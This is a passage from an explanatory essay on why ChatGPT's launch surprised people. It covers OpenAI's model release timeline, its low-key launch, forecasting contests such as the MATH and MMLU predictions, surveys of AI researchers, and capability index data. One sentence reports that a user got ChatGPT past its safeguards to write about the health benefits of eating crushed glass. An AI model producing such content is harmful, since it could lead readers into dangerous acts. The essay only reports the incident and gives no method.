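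| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT | API customers, as the default model |
| 15 March 2022 | text-davinci-002, the first GPT-3.5 model for general text | API customers, including through the Playground |
| 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-003, also GPT-3.5 | API customers |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Anyone who signed up, free on a website |

In March 2022, OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* presented text-davinci-002 as a new version of GPT-3 that could add text in the middle of a document as well as at the end. The name GPT-3.5 did not appear until the week of ChatGPT's launch, when VentureBeat (2022) reported the release of text-davinci-003.

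According to a Scale AI blog post quoted by VentureBeat, text-davinci-002 was trained on human-written answers and highly rated model answers, whereas text-davinci-003 was trained with full RLHF. So API customers had access to the first GPT-3.5 model more than eight months before ChatGPT's release, but to the version with full RLHF only two days before it.

### A "low-key research preview"

OpenAI first thought of a chatbot as a way to improve its language models, because users' replies would show when the model had done well. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) dates the start of this work to early 2022. Evan Morikawa, an engineering manager at OpenAI, told *Inside OpenAI* (Gergely, 2023) that development of what became ChatGPT began that summer. The two dates may refer to different stages of the project.

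The first testers were not very excited. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that people didn't know what to talk to the chatbot about. "None of us were that enamored by it," he said of ChatGPT in a Forbes interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2025)). OpenAI turned to chatbots for specialists but lacked suitable data to train them. In November it went back to the general chatbot and decided to let the public try it.

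Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, remembered the tests more favourably. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), he said the private beta had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy the chatbot. But he also knew that many earlier attempts at a general chatbot had failed.

OpenAI gave the launch of ChatGPT so little attention that many employees outside the project, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice it. Some who did notice bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Staff later put the phrase "low-key research preview" on laptop stickers, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023).

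OpenAI's leaders had underestimated demand too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in January that he would have expected about a tenth as much of everything, including the hype. John Schulman, a co-founder, told Heaven that he had expected a following but nothing like this much mainstream popularity. Both men knew what the model could do, so their surprise was about the public's response.

In the most famous estimate of ChatGPT's early growth, analysts at the investment bank UBS said it had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Around the same time, two people with access to the actual figures said it had fewer, with more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*.

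The two estimates are hard to reconcile. Five million visits a day is about 155 million in a month, which averages about one and a half visits each for 100 million users, or about five each for 30 million. The lower figure seems more plausible for January, although usage was growing quickly and the two sources may have counted users differently. Even 30 million would be 300 times the highest guess for the first week.

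ChatGPT kept growing after the novelty had worn off. Altman announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, and the number had reached 900 million by February 2026.

### Models the public could not try

While developers used GPT-3 through the API, other companies had trained models that outsiders could not use. These included Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher and Chinchilla both beat GPT-3 on MMLU. Researchers could read papers about these models, but people who judged AI by the products available to them could not see this progress.

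Google also had LaMDA, which it had designed for conversation. When ChatGPT launched, Google was only gradually letting people try LaMDA in a test environment, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. DeepMind had recently presented Sparrow, a chatbot that had also learned from human feedback and could search the internet, but decided not to release it for what The Decoder calls security reasons.

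Large companies also had more to lose from mistakes. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that even one factual error by Google's or Microsoft's systems became a big issue because people expected a search engine to be right. People were more forgiving of a playful chatbot from a smaller company. Agarwal was describing rivals and a business partner, but her explanation fits what happened next. Google reportedly declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, and by February it was speeding up LaMDA's release, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from*. Factual errors were still a risk, but waiting had become riskier than before.

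OpenAI was holding back a stronger model, GPT-4. Kahn reported in January 2023 that it was in beta testing, and OpenAI released it in March. The public therefore got access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 less than four months apart. ChatGPT's underlying model had been ready since early 2022, so the delay in releasing it probably made the two advances look closer together than they were.

### Was ChatGPT only better presented?

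Writing on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper explained ChatGPT's success by comparing it with InstructGPT, which used the same basic technology. Anyone who made an account could already use InstructGPT, but its users were mainly a small community of researchers. Cotra and Piper wrote that the difference between the two products was "essentially presentation, user experience, and marketing".

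The Playground was uninviting. It showed users settings such as "temperature", which controls how random the output is, and "frequency penalty", which discourages repetition. Experts found these useful, but a casual visitor had no reason to know what they meant. ChatGPT was free, and it hid these settings, leaving little more than a box to type in.

People who built ChatGPT largely agreed that it was not a great technical advance. Schulman told Heaven that it scored about the same as earlier models on standard benchmarks. Leike said that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year.

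But OpenAI had also changed the model. The company had people write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, added these to the InstructGPT data, and had trainers rank alternative replies within conversations. Fedus said the conversational data had "a big positive impact". Schulman thought ChatGPT was better at working out what a user meant.

OpenAI's launch announcement for ChatGPT included an example in which its answer differed in substance from InstructGPT's. The prompt asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT wrote that Columbus had died in 1506, then described what might have surprised him if he had come in 2015. OpenAI chose the example, so it can't show how often the models differed like this, but a user who got ChatGPT's answer would reasonably trust the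 program more.

The interface and the training also depended on each other. A chat window invites follow-up requests such as "make it shorter", which only work if the model treats the earlier text as a conversation. Putting InstructGPT in ChatGPT's chat window would have tested how much the interface contributed. Comparing the two products' popularity is a poor substitute because they also differed in price and training.

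The release timing further weakens this comparison. The API model most like ChatGPT, text-davinci-003, came out only two days before it, which was too short a time to show whether it would have stayed a niche product. The models that did stay niche for months were older, and the most recent of them had not had the full RLHF training.

"Marketing" is the least convincing part of Cotra and Piper's explanation, since OpenAI did so little of it. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling with other people's screenshots of ChatGPT. Conversations are easy to share and understand, which may have promoted ChatGPT more effectively than an advertising campaign would have.

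Brockman's account of the early testers suggests that public release also helped people discover what to ask. A few people with an empty text box may not think of much, but some of a million users will try repairing code, writing a recipe or drafting a television script, and everyone else can copy the ideas that work. According to Kahn, people did all three tasks within 24 hours of the launch.

Cotra and Piper are mostly right about capability as measured by benchmarks, but they leave out training improvements that made the model more useful in conversation. The interface and free access probably explain most of the jump in visibility.

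### Public chatbots that failed

Free access and a chat window were not enough to make a language model succeed with the public. Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 a few months before ChatGPT, but it flopped. In November 2022 Meta also released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, and took it down after three days.

BlenderBot is better evidence than Galactica that a chatbot needs more than a public release to keep users, because people could talk to it and few chose to continue. Galactica was withdrawn before it had time to find an audience, so it mainly shows how badly a release could go. VentureBeat's reporter, who had been disappointed to learn that Galactica had produced antisemitic text, asked ChatGPT for antisemitic jokes on the day it was released and was relieved by its safeguards.

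Those safeguards were far from complete. On the same day, a user got ChatGPT to write about the health benefits of eating crushed glass. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, replied, "Yikes! Who needs Galactica when have ChatGPT?" ChatGPT could fail much as Galactica had, but it often refused harmful requests, and OpenAI had described it as an early research release with many limitations.

We can't tell from two failures what Meta's systems lacked, because Meta's models, training and public reputation all differed from OpenAI's. But BlenderBot's failure shows that not every free chatbot from a large AI company would have caught on in 2022.

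### The ELIZA effect

A more sceptical explanation is that ChatGPT seemed intelligent mainly because it was fluent. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that could play a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what the user typed, then gave a stock reply or turned the user's own words into a question. If a user wrote about feeling sad, it might ask how long they had felt that way. The program had no knowledge of sadness, but some users confided in it as if it understood them. People's tendency to credit fluent programs with understanding is now called the ELIZA effect.

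ChatGPT encouraged this effect by writing confidently in the first person. OpenAI warned at launch that its answers could be "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical". Altman told an audience in January 2023 that such systems are impressive in a first demonstration but show their weaknesses after a hundred uses. Newcomers were therefore likely to form too favourable an impression from their first conversation.

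RLHF may even strengthen the effect, because it rewards answers that people like. OpenAI acknowledged that its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, which made ChatGPT wordy. The contractors may likewise have preferred InstructGPT partly because its answers merely looked helpful. But that doesn't easily explain why InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the contractors could check the answer against the prompt.

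The ELIZA effect also does not easily explain the timing. People were just as easily impressed by fluent text in 2020, when GPT-3 could already produce it. The chat format might have triggered the effect more strongly than GPT-3's completions did, but BlenderBot also had a chat format and was unsuccessful.

It also can't explain uses in which a mistake shows up quickly, such as repairing code. ChatGPT's continued growth suggests that many people kept finding it worth their time, though we can't tell from the number of users alone how many of its answers were right.

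The effect most plausibly explains early reactions to essays, advice and factual answers, which readers often judged by how they sounded. It probably made the advance look larger than it was, especially to people who tried ChatGPT only a few times.

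## What researchers, forecasters and the public expected

OpenAI's staff misjudged how popular ChatGPT would be, but they knew what it could do. Everyone else had to guess how good language models would become. Some researchers and forecasters wrote down their guesses in advance, so their errors can be measured. Others described their surprise only afterwards, and may have remembered it as greater than it was.

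### The specialists' shock in 2020

In June 2020, nearly two and a half years before ChatGPT, GPT-3 shocked many of the 19 language researchers who later spoke to Quanta Magazine. Callison-Burch, who felt it could redo his students' dissertations, says he had a "career-existential crisis". Potts tried to show his colleagues that GPT-3 had only memorised whatever impressed them. He gave it logic questions he expected it to fail, but after trying again he had to admit to the group that it was "much more than a party trick". Rajani found serious faults in the model, which answered no when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. But she also found it mind-boggling that three or four lines of ordinary language could teach it a new task.

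Researchers were surprised partly because they had expected progress to need new ideas. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, recalls that people generally assumed transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. Raymond Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin found the transformer paper interesting but not a breakthrough when his reading group discussed it in 2017. He still thinks the transformer is the wrong kind of model for language, but he had not realised that such a model could do amazing things if it learned from enough data.

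Some researchers avoided GPT-3 for reasons other than doubt about its abilities. According to Bowman, researchers in the field frowned for a while on studies that were mainly about GPT-3, because it was a private product that they had to pay to use. Critics called such work "API science" and complained that nobody could reproduce it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued that a model trained only on the form of language could never engage with its meaning, however fluent it became. Her claim was about understanding, so better test scores could not refute it, and she has not changed her mind.

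Quanta Magazine published these recollections about five years after GPT-3 was released, and 19 people can't represent a whole field. But the recollections do show that a specialist could be badly shaken in 2020 by a model that most of the public had never heard of.

### Why some people expected scale to work

Bowman was less surprised than most. He checked each result as researchers submitted it to a public ranking of language systems, and he noticed that more and more of them came from scaling up old or simple ideas. He concluded that how far the technology would go depended mainly on scale, and began to ask what would happen if the trend continued for a few years.

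In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat all others "by a large margin". On this view, building a grammar or other expert knowledge into a system may help at first, but a simpler system that learns from enough data will overtake it. A year later, Kaplan and colleagues quantified the benefit of computing power with scaling laws, which showed that loss fell predictably as compute grew.

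These arguments were public before GPT-3 came out, but not everyone had encountered them. Bowman says that the people in industry who did much of the early work on scaling had little contact with academic language researchers, who saw them as outsiders. The arguments also did not include dates for when particular abilities would appear. Someone who accepted them in 2020 would have expected better models by 2022, but could not have predicted whether those models would write a decent history essay.

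### What language researchers believed in mid-2022

About half a year before ChatGPT's release, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) asked language researchers whether they agreed with a list of controversial statements. The respondents also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree with each one.

In one survey, only 17% of researchers agreed that scaling up existing techniques with whatever computing power and data might exist this century would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree. No other statement in the survey had a larger gap between actual and predicted agreement.

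The 17% is not the share of researchers who expected rapid progress. To agree, they had to believe that existing techniques would be enough for every important problem. A researcher could reject that and still expect something as good as ChatGPT within a year. Milder statements did much better:

- 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, a term the survey deliberately left undefined.
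- 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some sense.

But half also thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and more than 72% thought the field focused too much on scale. Nearly a third expected funding and jobs in the field to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years.

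Michael and colleagues suggest that the popular debate about scaling did not reflect what most researchers thought, probably because believers in scale were more visible. Dugan, who was attending his first conference, read the survey and thought, "They sound like nutcases." He told Quanta Magazine that before ChatGPT came out, he had dismissed the people who believed scaling would lead to general intelligence.

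The results cover 327 researchers, about 5% of those who had published enough to qualify. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of members of the field's main association, and more than a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Nearly three-quarters worked in universities, and researchers at the companies training the largest models might have answered differently.

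### A contest to predict test scores

Surveys about the distant future are hard to check. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted forecasts that would soon prove right or wrong. In August 2021 he started a contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. They predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

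The forecasters gave probabilities for the whole range of possible scores instead of a single number, so Steinhardt could check how much uncertainty they had expressed as well as how close their best guesses were.

Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, tested language models. MMLU's creators designed its exam-style questions to be harder than those in earlier tests. MATH consists of problems from competitions for strong high-school students, and the system has to produce the answer itself. When MATH appeared in early 2021, the best model scored about 7%, while the computer science students who tried it scored between 40% and 90%. Its creators, who included members of Steinhardt's group, found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and they expected substantial progress to need better algorithms as well as scale. At least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because it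 was so far beyond models' abilities.

| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

Both results were far outside what the forecasters had considered likely. Planned Obsolescence points out that they had thought a score above 20% on MATH was extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had thought even their MATH forecasts were too optimistic.

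The forecasters somewhat underestimated progress on the third benchmark, recognising what happens in short videos, and somewhat overestimated it on the fourth, recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system.

Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express, which may have made the errors look worse. One participant thought that without this limit the MMLU result might have fallen within his range, but the MATH result would very probably still have been above it. Steinhardt also paid a separate group of forecasters with a good record, who worked without the limit, to predict the MATH score in 2026. They put the chance of a score above 50% at only about one in four, even with four more years to reach it.

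### How Minerva reached 50% on MATH

The winning score came from Minerva, a model Google researchers built from PaLM. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes three things that helped it.

First, they continued PaLM's training on mathematical text. They collected 38.5 billion tokens from scientific papers and from web pages that contained formulas. The process normally used to clean web text can destroy mathematical notation, so they changed it to preserve the formulas. They trained the largest model on 26 billion tokens of the new mixture.

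Second, Minerva used chain-of-thought prompting, which other Google researchers had introduced a few months earlier. Its input contained four solved problems.

Third, it attempted each problem many times and gave the answer that came up most often. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually only one right answer. Suppose a model gets the right answer in 30% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer comes up in more than 10%. A single attempt will probably fail, but the right answer will almost certainly be the most common one among 64 attempts. If one wrong answer is more common than the right one, this method makes the result worse.

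The table shows the scores on MATH for three sizes of model.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The MATH paper was right that size alone would bring slow progress. Making PaLM more than 60 times as large raised its score by only about seven percentage points, and the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM. But the improvements the paper said were needed arrived within about a year and a half, and none required a new type of network. After that, increasing size helped much more, and the largest Minerva scored almost 20 points higher than the smallest on a single attempt.

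The score is slightly inflated because Lewkowycz and colleagues marked only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning counted as correct if it reached the right result.

Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. The best earlier published score that Lewkowycz and colleagues list is 6.9%, so if the paper had appeared a day later, the forecast of 13% might have been judged too optimistic. Setting the date in advance makes the test fair, but one year's result on one benchmark can depend on when a single team finishes its paper.

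Yet the published record also understated what existing models could do, because it did not include a score for davinci-002, the latest model that OpenAI had made public. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it, it scored 19.1% without Minerva's special training, already well above the forecast.

The surprise on MMLU had a different cause. The 68% matches Chinchilla's score. A forecaster who plotted scores against parameter count would also have missed this, because Chinchilla was smaller than Gopher.

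### Better forecasts for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and this time he did well. The best score on MATH rose to 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a result that low or lower. GPT-4 raised the record on MMLU to 86.4%, his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, had expected slightly faster progress than he had, and he judged its forecasts a little better than his own.

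Hypermind's forecasters did less well, although they had a month longer. The MATH result fell within their range, but they badly underestimated the MMLU result for the second year running. In July their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, below the roughly 74% that Steinhardt had said would come from simply combining what Chinchilla and Minerva had already shown.

Steinhardt had also written down his reasons. For MMLU, he expected most of the gain to come from better general-purpose models rather than work aimed at the benchmark, and GPT-4 was such a model. For MATH, he listed several possible improvements, most of which happened. But he forgot that larger models would also learn from more text, and that the next record might come from a model with less specialised maths training than Minerva. The two good forecasts could still have been luck, and he assessed them himself, although anyone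 could check his assessment against what he had published.

### A tournament with low expectations

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also held in 2022, brought together AI specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. Participants made forecasts on many subjects, including the best scores on MATH and MMLU in 2024 and 2030, then tried to persuade one another where they disagreed.

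In the first round, the superforecasters thought there was a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering, and a year later the record was almost 70%. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the second round. The AI specialists were more optimistic, with a median forecast of 80% for 2024.

In August 2023, before the 2024 results were in, Steinhardt assessed the final forecasts by comparing them with Metaculus forecasts at the time. Results should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile about 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would. For the specialists, the chances were 15% and 30%. By this measure, both groups had underestimated progress, but the superforecasters had done worse.

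Not every participant was guessing. One declined to forecast MMLU because he had already learned GPT-4's score, months before the public did.

Both groups' forecasts of training costs were much further off. They expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. At the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Cottier and colleagues estimated, costs would rise about 1,100-fold in eight years, so a $180 million run in 2030 would imply that the most expensive run of 2022 cost about $160,000. Epoch AI has since estimated that the most advanced models already cost hundreds of millions of dollars each.

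The specialists initially forecast much higher costs than the superforecasters. According to the tournament's report, the specialists lowered their forecasts after the discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. On this question, persuasion led the better-informed group to change its forecasts in the wrong direction.

### When would machines match people?

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. It asks them when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, whether or not anyone uses it. It defines the term as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The last column gives the year by which the combined answers put the chance of reaching this point at 50%.

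| Survey took place | Researchers | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The first result comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts repeated almost all of its questions in the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The group published the fourth survey only in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

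*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the expected date moved by one year in the six years to 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during that second period. If researchers had expected models this good to arrive when they did, they would have had little reason to change a long-term forecast on seeing them, so the shift is a rough measure of how surprised they were.

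GPT-3 alarmed some language researchers in 2020 but did not noticeably change the expectations of machine-learning researchers in general. A separate survey in late 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used a different definition and got a date of 2060, the same as AI Impacts got in 2022. Researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019 gave a later date the second time, 2076 instead of 2062, but the group was too small for the change to mean much.

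The exact years are not very reliable. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, the 50% date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. The two questions should have similar answers, and Portfolio reports that the researchers can't fully explain the gap. Still, the dates for both have moved earlier, with the one for occupations going from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023.

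Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that to calculate the results, analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

The choice of respondents also affects the results. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, while the fourth covered six conferences and journals. Only about a tenth of those invited to the fourth survey replied, and it probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

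A survey's result can depend heavily on who answers it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median date between 2040 and 2050 from answers collected in 2012 and 2013, which is close to the latest result. Of the 170 people who answered, 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Only 29 were among the most-cited researchers in AI, so the similar dates don't mean that experts had been right all along and briefly lost confidence.

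### Milestones that arrived early

AI Impacts also asked about smaller achievements, which are easier to check. Planned Obsolescence found that the 2016 respondents had predicted these reasonably well, although they expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language and programming.

The mid-2022 respondents made worse forecasts. They expected AI to take years to write an essay for a high-school history class, or to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert when the answers were easy to find on Google. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

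The essay is the clearer case, because whether ChatGPT or GPT-4 answered factual questions better than an expert depends on how much weight one gives to the facts they invented. An expert with access to Google would seldom invent any.

These researchers were also predicting something that partly existed already, since OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT before AI Impacts sent out its questions. Some of their error therefore came from not knowing what models could already do, or how much instruction tuning would improve them, rather than from misjudging how fast the technology would advance.

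Several eminent researchers have said they were surprised. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had thought that anything remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and later said the accelerating progress had caught him completely off guard. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that the "giant leap" of systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others.

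A panel of experts that reviews the state of AI every five years concluded in 2026 that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where the technology would be (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*).

### What the public expected

Before 2022, the public may have expected faster progress in AI than experts did, though the evidence is thin. For the 2017 survey on technological unemployment, the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked experts and non-experts when machines would reach a high level of intelligence. The non-experts' median answer was 2039, much earlier than the experts', according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

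Walsh's non-experts were online readers of an article about Libratus, a program that had beaten professional poker players. They were interested in AI and had just read about one of its successes, so they were not typical of the public. Still, their answers show that someone could expect human-level machines within a few decades and be astonished by a chatbot in 2022, because expecting such machines by 2039 doesn't involve predicting which abilities will come first, or when.

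In more recent surveys, the public is more cautious than the experts. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Portfolio cites, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. This measures hope more than knowledge, since someone can expect rapid progress and dislike it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks both groups to forecast progress directly, and the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of its forecasts. For example, experts predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%.

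Walsh's readers and the later respondents were different kinds of people answering different questions, so these figures don't show that people became more cautious after ChatGPT.

### Misjudging exponential growth

Psychologists have found that people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity repeatedly multiplies by the same factor. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Wagenaar and Sagaria, 1975), participants saw numbers or graphs that grew exponentially and estimated a later value by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give an estimate below a tenth of the correct value. Instructions about exponential growth did not improve their estimates.

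An error of this size is easy to make at AI's growth rates. Suppose the compute used for the largest training run rises from 1 unit to 5 and then to 25 in successive years. Someone who expects it to keep rising by 20 units a year will predict 65 units two years later. If it keeps growing fivefold each year, the real figure will be 625.

In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) found that people make a related mistake about loans. They used surveys that had asked American households how much they would repay in total on a purchase in monthly instalments, and what interest rate this implied. Almost everyone underestimated the rate. For example, a $1,000 loan repaid in 12 monthly instalments of $100 has an interest rate of about 35% a year. The rate seems to be 20% because the repayments total $1,200, but the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first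 month. Households that made larger errors tended to borrow more and save less than similar households.

Neither study was about AI, so using them to explain the surprise at ChatGPT is an inference. The inference seems most plausible for the 2022 tournament's forecasts of training costs, because those costs had been growing by a multiple each year. Even there, participants may have understood the growth but expected companies to stop paying for it.

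The tendency to underestimate exponential growth is a weaker explanation for forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores, which can't grow exponentially for long because they are capped at 100%. It explains even less about the public's expectations, because people can only underestimate a trend this way if they have seen it, and very few people outside the field were following training compute or benchmark scores.

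### Two distant glimpses

A better explanation for most people is that they rarely looked at AI, and what they saw was out of date. For example, someone might have bought a smart speaker in 2016, used it every day and first tried ChatGPT in December 2022. The speaker's underlying design changed little, so even with daily use, its owner in 2021 was still seeing roughly the AI of 2016.

Over the same period, researchers saw a better language model almost every year, while smart speaker owners saw the same timers and music until ChatGPT, which could write essays. At the 4.7-fold yearly growth Epoch AI measured, training compute rose more than 20,000-fold between the launches of Google Assistant and ChatGPT.

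Nobody can tell from two observations so far apart whether progress came in a sudden jump, a steady climb or several smaller jumps. A jump also seemed more likely than it was because the speaker's owner saw no sign of progress in between. It would have been reasonable for the owner to extend that flat line into 2023 and expect the speaker to keep doing little more than setting timers.

The smart speaker's owner was also comparing two different technologies, an intent-and-slot system and a language model. Part of the leap they saw was the switch from one to the other, which would have looked abrupt even if both had been improving at a constant rate.

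If this explanation is right, people should have been astonished whenever they first saw a strong language model, not only in late 2022. Dugan's experience fits, because everyone he showed GPT-3 to in 2020 was "blown away". Callison-Burch's fits too, because the shock of GPT-3 made ChatGPT less shocking. But ChatGPT still shocked Beltagy, who worked on language models for a living.

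## Whether progress itself sped up

Someone who compares a smart speaker with ChatGPT will see a leap even if research advances steadily. Research could also have sped up around the same time, but showing that requires separate evidence. Progress can speed up when one new model is far above the trend, or when the trend itself gets steeper without any single model standing out.

### How big a jump has to be

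AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, calls a jump well above the previous trend a discontinuity and measures its size in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, the winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2011 and by 9.4 in 2012, when AlexNet won. At the 2011 rate, the 2012 improvement would have taken nearly four years. This is only a rough illustration because it bases the trend on a single year.

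In 2020 AI Impacts published a historical study of several dozen technological trends. It found ten events that were each worth more than a century of earlier progress, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable (for message speed) and the first nuclear weapons (for explosive power per unit of weight). AI Impacts included many of the trends because people had suggested them as likely examples of such jumps, so the study shows that enormous jumps happen, but not how often they do in a typical technology.

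Measuring a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate works only if there was some earlier progress, because at a rate of zero any improvement equals an infinite number of years. Testing GPT-3 or ChatGPT this way requires a metric on which older language models also visibly improved.

### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark rarely covers enough years. Weak models all score near zero on it, strong ones all score near 100%, and it only separates the models in between. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is then:

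score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. If the slope (α) were 0.2, for example, a model ten points below that level would score 12%, one ten points above it 88%, and one twenty points above it 98%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Scores from models tested on both easy and hard benchmarks show how much the benchmarks differ in difficulty. For example, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, but only 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American mathematics competition. Epoch AI can use such results to compare a 2023 model tested only on GSM8K with a 2025 model tested only on OTIS Mock AIME. One version of the index used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks.

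In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months. Real data from around ChatGPT's launch are much sparser than the simulated data.

### The scores around ChatGPT's launch

Epoch AI normally leaves models from before 2023 out of the index because they were tested on too few of the benchmarks. For a study of long-run trends, it included models from as far back as December 2021. It warned readers to be careful with the estimates for these earlier models, and the intervals in the table show how uncertain they are.

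| Model | Date in the index | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3–109.5 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | January 2022 | 104.6 | 80.0–111.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | January 2022 | 110.0 | 93.9–127.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 114.6 | 98.9–118.8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |

GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, enters the index eight months before ChatGPT came out. No dated model in the data beats it until GPT-4, so ChatGPT launched in the middle of a year in which the top score did not rise. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat version from November 2023, scored 117.2, practically the same as GPT-3.5. This agrees with John Schulman's recollection that ChatGPT did about as well as earlier models on standard benchmarks.

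If there was a jump, it came in March 2022 with GPT-3.5, which only OpenAI's API customers could use at the time. It scored 8.6 points above the previous record, or about one year of progress at the average of 8.3 points a year that Epoch AI found for the period before April 2024. For customers who moved from InstructGPT to GPT-3.5, the gain was 14 points in seven weeks, or about 20 months of progress at that rate.

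Neither figure comes close to the century-sized jumps in AI Impacts' study. If the previous record holder's true score was at the bottom of its interval and GPT-3.5's was at the top, the jump would be 28 points, or about three and a half years of progress. GPT-3.5 would not have set a record if its true score was at the bottom of its interval.

This is still not a proper test, because the old rate should come from models released before the jump, and the index has almost none. Epoch AI left out its only two data points from 2019 and 2020. The old rate of 8.3 points a year includes GPT-3.5 itself and two years of later models. With so few early models, the index also can't show whether GPT-3 was a jump in 2020.

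### A steeper line from 2024

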